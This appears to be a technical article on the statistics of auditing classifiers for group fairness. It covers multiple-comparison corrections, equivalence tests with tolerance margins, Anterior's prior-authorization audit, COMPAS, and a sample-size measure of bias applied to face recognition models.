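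The Bonferroni cut-off for ten comparisons is 2.81, which flags two groups. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but flags three. It tests the highest score at 5% divided by ten, the next at 5% divided by nine, and so on, and stops at the first score that is not significant. Holm's method never flags fewer groups than Bonferroni, but Bonferroni's main advantage is that it also gives simple confidence intervals.

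False-discovery control limits the average share of false alarms among the flagged groups rather than the chance of any false alarm. The usual version, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% × 1/10, the second with 5% × 2/10, and so on. It flags every group up to the last one whose probability is within its limit. The fifth-highest score, 2.3, has a probability of 2.1%, which is below its limit of 2.5%, so the procedure flags five groups. Morla and colleagues used this procedure for their 34 combinations.

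A single chi-squared test checks whether all ten groups match the benchmark. The squared scores add up to at least 43.8, above the 5% threshold of 18.3, so at least one group differs.

Partial pooling adjusts the estimates instead of the cut-off. It moves each group's rate towards the average, and moves the least precise estimates furthest:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \bar p + \frac{V}{V+SE_k^2}\,(p_k-\bar p),$$

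where $V$ is the true variance between groups. The auditor can estimate $V$ with the corrected variance. Suppose the average error rate is 5%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a group of 50 people has an observed rate of 12%. Its standard error is about 3.1 points, so its adjusted rate is 7.1%. In a group of 5,000, the same observed rate would fall only to 11.8%.

| Method | What it protects against | Main cost |
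|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Even one false alarm | Misses many real gaps |
| Holm | Even one false alarm | Still misses many real gaps, and has no simple intervals |
| False-discovery control | A high share of false alarms among flagged groups | Accepts some false alarms |
| One chi-squared test | False alarms from testing each group separately | Doesn't identify the groups, and can miss a single gap |
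| Partial pooling | Exaggerated estimates for small groups | Can hide a small group's unusually high error rate |

Holm's method suits an audit in which one flagged group could lead to a lawsuit or a ban. False-discovery control is better for a first screening, when the auditor can collect more data on each flagged group but would not investigate a missed gap. Partial pooling gives better estimates on average, but it assumes that the groups resemble one another. This is least safe to assume for a small group with an unusual problem, such as people who wear a rare style of head covering that makes a face recognition system fail. Collecting more cases from that group is the only way to find out whether its high error rate is real.

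## Two proposals of 2026 for separating the gap from the size of the test

An N-sigma score depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data the auditor collected. Two proposals of 2026 try to separate the two. Anterior, a company that makes software for handling prior authorization (an insurer's advance approval of medical treatment), compares an interval for the gap with a tolerance it set beforehand. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues replace the score with the number of cases a test would need to detect the gap.

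### Anterior's evaluation of its own software

Anterior's software reads a patient's records and the insurer's guideline for the treatment, then recommends approving the request or escalating it to a person. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* covers 7,166 requests under 27 guidelines. One fixed version of the software handled every request, and nurses then reviewed them. Any disagreement with the nurse counts as an error. The software made 230 false approvals and 203 unnecessary escalations, an overall error rate of 6.0%.

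The company compared error rates instead of approval rates because medical guidelines can properly lead to different approval rates for groups such as younger and older patients. It used a two-proportion z-test on each pair of groups only as an initial screen. It based its verdict on whether a 95% interval for the gap stayed within 5 percentage points of zero, both before and after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

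| Groups | Cases | Error rates | Score | Interval for the gap, in points | Adjusted interval, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −0.91 | −1.74 to 0.65 | −0.64 to 1.57 | Within the margin |
| Aged 22–50, aged 51 and over | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −0.79 | −1.69 to 0.71 | −1.05 to 1.45 | Within the margin |
| Low, high socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | 0.10 | −2.55 to 2.83 | −3.02 to 2.28 | Within the margin |
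| Non-white, white | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −0.26 | −4.82 to 3.68 | −5.01 to 5.69 | Inconclusive |

The adjustment is necessary because some guidelines produce more errors than others. If women more often requested treatments with difficult guidelines, their error rate would be higher even if the software treated both sexes alike. Anterior therefore fitted a logistic regression that estimates each case's probability of error from the patient's group, the guideline and the patient's age (or sex, in the comparison by age). It then used the regression to estimate what the error rate would be if every case came from one group, did the same for the other group, and subtracted one rate from the other. It repeated the calculation on 1,000 bootstrap samples to get the adjusted intervals in the table. Most of the adjusted gaps have the opposite sign from the unadjusted ones, probably because the regression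 subtracted the groups in the other order, but the sign doesn't matter when the margin is the same in both directions.

The error rate limits what these results can establish in two ways. If the nurses were harsher on one group and the software copied them, their decisions would match and the evaluation would record no error. The error rate also combines two mistakes that have opposite effects on patients. If one group had 5% unnecessary escalations and 1% false approvals, and the other had the reverse, both would have a 6% error rate, but the first would face far more delays.

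### How an equivalence test works

Unlike a significance test, an equivalence test starts by supposing that the gap is unacceptably large and looks for evidence that it isn't. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin $\delta$, the limit of an acceptable gap in either direction.
2. Suppose that the true gap is $+\delta$, and calculate how many standard errors the observed gap $g$ lies below it: $(\delta-g)/SE$.
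3. Suppose that the true gap is $-\delta$, and calculate how many standard errors the observed gap lies above it: $(g+\delta)/SE$.
4. If both results exceed 1.645, which leaves 5% in one tail of the normal curve, conclude that the true gap is within the margin.

The unpooled standard error is right here because neither step assumes that the error rates are equal. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether a 90% interval, 1.645 standard errors to either side of the observed gap, fits inside the margin. A 90% interval is enough because the true gap can't be above $+\delta$ and below $-\delta$ at once, so the risk of wrongly accepting an excessive gap is at most 5%.

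The table applies a margin of 2 percentage points to four invented tests.

| Cases per group | Error rates | Score | 90% interval, in points | Significant gap? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6.0%, 5.0% | 4.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 300 | 6.0%, 5.0% | 0.5 | −2.1 to 4.1 | No | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 5.2%, 5.0% | 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.9 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 8.0%, 5.0% | 6.1 | 2.2 to 3.8 | Yes | No |

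With 20,000 cases per group, the 1-point gap is 4.4 standard errors above zero, 4.4 below the upper margin and 13 above the lower one, so the gap is real and acceptably small. With 300 cases per group, the same gap is 0.5 standard errors below the upper margin and 1.6 above the lower one, so the auditor can't establish that there is a gap or that any gap is acceptable. The third test has the same score of 0.5 but establishes that the gap is small. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for this purpose, because articles often report results like the second as "no difference".

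Equivalence testing also removes the incentive to test few people, because a company needs enough data to narrow the interval. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, favour equivalence tests for regulatory audits because these tests put the burden of proof on the company. Their procedure has three verdicts: pass if the interval is inside the margin, fail if it is entirely outside, and insufficient information otherwise.

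### Why the result for race was inconclusive

Anterior had enough data to pass the comparisons by sex, age and socioeconomic status, but 87% of the records lacked the patient's race. The comparison by race included only 164 non-white patients, with about 11 errors among them. Its unadjusted interval fit within 5 points of zero, but Anterior treated the result as inconclusive, partly because the test had only 51% power to detect a 5-point gap. Low power was an unnecessary reason, since a small sample already widens the interval. The three adjusted intervals were a better reason, because they all extended beyond 5 points. Each was also more than 10 points wide, too wide to fit between −5 and +5, so the software could not have passed even if the measured gap had been zero.

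The company made its equivalence test stricter than usual by using a 95% interval instead of a 90% one. If the bootstrap results were roughly normal, the 90% intervals for race would all have fitted inside the margin, one of them only just. Caution was still sensible, because when the company excluded patients whose type of insurance was unknown and adjusted for guideline and socioeconomic status, the gap became −3.9 points, with an interval from −12.7 to 4.2.

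Recording race in more cases would help more than using a different interval. If the true gap were zero and the mix of patients stayed the same, roughly 2,200 cases with race recorded would give the software an 80% chance of passing with a 90% interval. The company already had more than three times that many cases in total.

### Who sets the margin?

Anterior set its own margin and described 5 points as the smallest difference considered material in a prior-authorization workflow. It gave no evidence about how errors affect patients. The margin is generous for software with an error rate of 6%, since a group with an error rate just under 11% could pass. The comparisons by sex and age would also have passed with a margin of 2 points, but the comparison by socioeconomic status would have needed slightly more than 3.

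A margin based on a ratio would have been much harder to meet. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) adapts the four-fifths rule from American employment law to a model's losses, which measure how bad its mistakes are. It allows a loss to rise to at most five-fourths of its original value. The same limit would allow an error rate of 6% to rise to 7.5%, a margin of 1.5 points. The men's error rate in Anterior's data was about 1.1 times the women's, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 1.3. Even the comparison by sex, with 6,505 cases, would have been inconclusive because the interval extends above 1.25.

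Statistics can't determine which margin is right. *baymedr*, a paper on software for analysing medical trials, leaves the decision to experts in the field or to regulatory guidelines. For example, Tomek and colleagues note that American drug regulators accept a generic drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for a ratio of measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* suggests asking how large a difference would justify rejecting a new treatment in favour of the established one. For Anterior, the question is how many extra errors for one group would make an insurer go back to having nurses assess every request. Patients might give a lower number than the insurer, because they bear the delays while the insurer saves on staff.

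Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect that their study has enough power to detect. This would be a bad rule for audits, because a smaller test would have a wider margin. With 100 cases per group, his method gives a margin of 0.41 standard deviations, or about 10 percentage points for an error rate of 6%.

Regulators have begun to propose margins. In 2023 Colorado drafted a rule for life insurers, quoted by the law firm Locke Lord (2023), that would have applied two tests to approval rates. An insurer could stop if the difference between racial groups was not statistically significant, and had to test further only if a significant difference was 5 percentage points or more. The second test keeps a trivial difference in a large sample from triggering further testing, but the first lets an insurer stop merely because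 it has little data. Colorado still had no testing rules when the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* excused life insurers from describing their tests in reports due in December 2024. A later amendment extended the waiver to car and health insurers, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

Whether the COMPAS risk scores are found to violate a tolerance can depend on the size of that tolerance. Among defendants with high scores, the share arrested again was 3.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, calculated with 90% confidence that the true gap was at least 2.5 points. They could therefore conclude that COMPAS violated a tolerance of 1 point, but not that it violated a tolerance of 3.

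Tang and colleagues' lower limit is too high because it treats the white defendants' rate as exact, although it comes from only 854 people. Including the uncertainty in both rates lowers the limit to 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%. They reported a violation of the 1-point tolerance at both levels, but only the one at 90% remains after this correction. With a 3-point tolerance, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The two-sided 90% interval runs from 0.6 to 7.1 points, so an auditor who had to prove a violation would clear COMPAS, but a company that had to prove compliance would not pass.

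### Bias as the sample size needed to detect it

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues avoid choosing a margin. They measure bias by asking how many cases per group a chi-squared test would need to detect the gap. If a small test would be enough, the classifier is very biased, and if only an enormous test would do, it is nearly fair. Their formula, a standard approximation from sample-size planning, is

$$N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}-\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}\right)^2,$$

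where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the two error rates, $z_\alpha$ is the score needed for significance, and $z_\beta$ is how far above that threshold the expected score must lie to give the desired power. For 90% power, $z_\beta$ is 1.282, because a normally distributed score exceeds a value 1.282 standard errors below its mean 90% of the time.

The standard error of an error rate, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, depends on the rate $p$, but transforming the rate to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ approximately removes this dependence. The slope of the transformation is $1/(2\sqrt{p(1-p)})$, and multiplying the standard error by this slope gives $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is the same for every rate. For a given $n$, equal distances on the arcsine scale are therefore about equally easy to detect.

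For error rates of 20% and 30%, the arcsines are 0.464 and 0.580, and the distance between them is 0.116. With $z_\alpha = 1.645$, the formula gives 319 cases per group.

| Error rates | Difference | Ratio | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 319 |
| 10%, 20% | 10 points | 2 | 213 |
| 0%, 10% | 10 points | Undefined | 42 |
| 5%, 10% | 5 points | 2 | 463 |
| 20%, 40% | 20 points | 2 | 88 |

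When errors are rarer, a 10-point difference counts as more biased and a ratio of 2 counts as less biased, so the measure is a compromise between the difference and the ratio. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues see this as an advantage for very accurate classifiers. As both error rates approach zero, the ratio can stay at 2 or fluctuate, but the required sample size grows without limit, so the measured bias approaches zero.

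The figures are less exact than they look. The value 1.645 is for a one-sided test, but a chi-squared test is two-sided and requires 1.96. Using 1.96 would raise the first figure from 319 to 391 and all the others by the same 23%. The approximation is also poor when one group has no errors. With 42 cases per group and true error rates of 0% and 10%, even a one-sided Fisher's exact test would detect the gap only about 41% of the time, not 90%.

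### The link with the N-sigma score

The required sample size is an N-sigma score with the actual sample size taken out. Suppose that an auditor tests $n$ cases per group, and write $d$ for the distance between the two arcsines. Each arcsine has a variance of $1/(4n)$, so the standard error of $d$ is $1/\sqrt{2n}$. The score on this scale is therefore

$$z = d\sqrt{2n}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d^2 = \frac{z^2}{2n}.$$

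Putting this into the formula for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{2d^2} = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{z}\right)^2.$$

If ten times as much data multiplies the score by the square root of ten, $n$ and $z^2$ both grow tenfold and $N$ stays the same. For error rates of 8% and 5%, $N$ is 1,142 whether the auditor tested a hundred people or a million. If several classifiers all have the same $n$, the one with the highest score has the lowest $N$, so the two measures rank them identically. $N$ therefore adds to the ranking only when the tests differ in size. If the two groups differ in size, $2n_1n_2/(n_1+n_2)$ replaces $n$.

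Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use as their example five face recognition models that were all tested on the same photographs. The data come from *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (Wu and Bowyer, 2023). Wu and Bowyer chose 90 people from each of eight groups and five photographs of each person, which gives ten same-person pairs per person, or 900 per group. The table compares the models' false non-match rates for Asian women and men. Rank 1 is the least biased.

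| Model | Women, men | Difference (rank) | Ratio (rank) | Cases needed (rank) | Arcsine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0%, 20.2% | 14.8 points (5) | 1.7 (1) | 154 (2) | 7.1 |
| 2 | 18.4%, 5.6% | 12.9 points (4) | 3.3 (5) | 101 (5) | 8.7 |
| 3 | 18.4%, 6.9% | 11.6 points (2) | 2.7 (2) | 135 (3) | 7.6 |
| 4 | 18.8%, 7.0% | 11.8 points (3) | 2.7 (3) | 131 (4) | 7.7 |
| 5 | 10.0%, 3.2% | 6.8 points (1) | 3.1 (4) | 214 (1) | 6.0 |

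Model 1 has the largest difference but the smallest ratio, and it comes second by required sample size. The example shows that the new measure can rank models differently from both the difference and the ratio. It also confirms that the measure and the score rank the models in the same order, as the last two columns show.

Model 1's high ranking is hard to defend from the users' point of view. It fails to recognise 35% of the pairs of Asian women. The other four models all make fewer errors for both sexes and have a smaller difference between the sexes, but three of them count as more biased than Model 1.

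### Estimated error rates treated as exact

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the significance level, the power and the choice of statistical test. Changing the level or the power multiplies every $N$ by the same constant, so they use the measure only to rank classifiers. A different test, however, could change the ranking. They also assume two groups of equal size and leave cases with more than two groups for later work.

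The decision to take the measured error rates "as given" has more serious consequences, because those rates are uncertain and $N$ magnifies the uncertainty when the gap is small. For Indian faces, model 2 had error rates of 4.00% for women and 3.89% for men, or 36 errors and 35. The formula gives an $N$ of about 536,000, the largest in the comparison. One more error among the women would have reduced it to about 133,000, and one more among the men would have made it infinite.

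Because $N$ is linked to the score, we can put an interval around it by adding and subtracting 1.96 from the score and converting both results. For model 2 on Indian faces, the score is 0.12, so plausible values of $N$ run from about 1,800 to infinity. For Asian faces, the intervals are 95 to 295 for model 1 and 122 to 472 for model 5. These overlap so much that the order of the two models is uncertain, although a paired analysis could be more precise because both models judged the same photographs. The true intervals are probably wider because the ten pairs from one person are not independent.

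Anterior's data show how $N$ can mislead when an auditor reports it without an interval. The data rule out a gap of 2 points between women and men, but they do not rule out a gap of more than 4 points between white and non-white patients. Yet $N$, calculated from the unadjusted scores, is about 32,000 for sex and 35,000 for race, which would suggest that the software is about equally fair in both respects. For socioeconomic status, $N$ is about 500,000, which would suggest that the software is fairest there, even though the interval is more than twice as wide as the one for sex.

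### Comparison with a difference or ratio and its interval

Readers who have the interval for a difference can apply Anterior's method with their own margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing the interval alongside the margin so that readers can see whether a slightly different margin would change the verdict. The verdict is useful for deciding whether to approve a product, but "within tolerance" on its own leaves out as much information as a score does.

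The required sample size is harder to interpret than either error rate. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues describe it as how long people can use an algorithm before its bias becomes detectable, but a gap that is easier to detect is not necessarily more harmful. Detecting the difference between error rates of 0% and 1% takes 427 cases per group, while detecting the difference between 49% and 50% takes about 42,800, although both gaps amount to one extra error per hundred people. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest that people may perceive the first difference more readily, as they do with a few black dots on a white background, but they have not tested this with classifiers. The sample-size formula is more useful for its original purpose of planning how many people to test.

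Differences and ratios measure things that matter more directly to the people affected. A difference of 1 percentage point means 100 extra errors in 10,000 cases, so an insurer or regulator can use it to estimate the total harm. A ratio compares one person's risk with another's and can show an imbalance that looks negligible in percentage points when errors are rare. But the ratio, unlike the difference and $N$, changes if the auditor counts correct decisions instead of errors.

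The difference between the error rates and their ratio can give quite different impressions of the same data. In Anterior's unadjusted comparison by race, the difference lies between −4.8 and 3.7 percentage points, which is inside the company's margin. The ratio lies between about 0.5 and 1.7, so the software could be making errors half as often for non-white patients as for white ones, or 70% more often.
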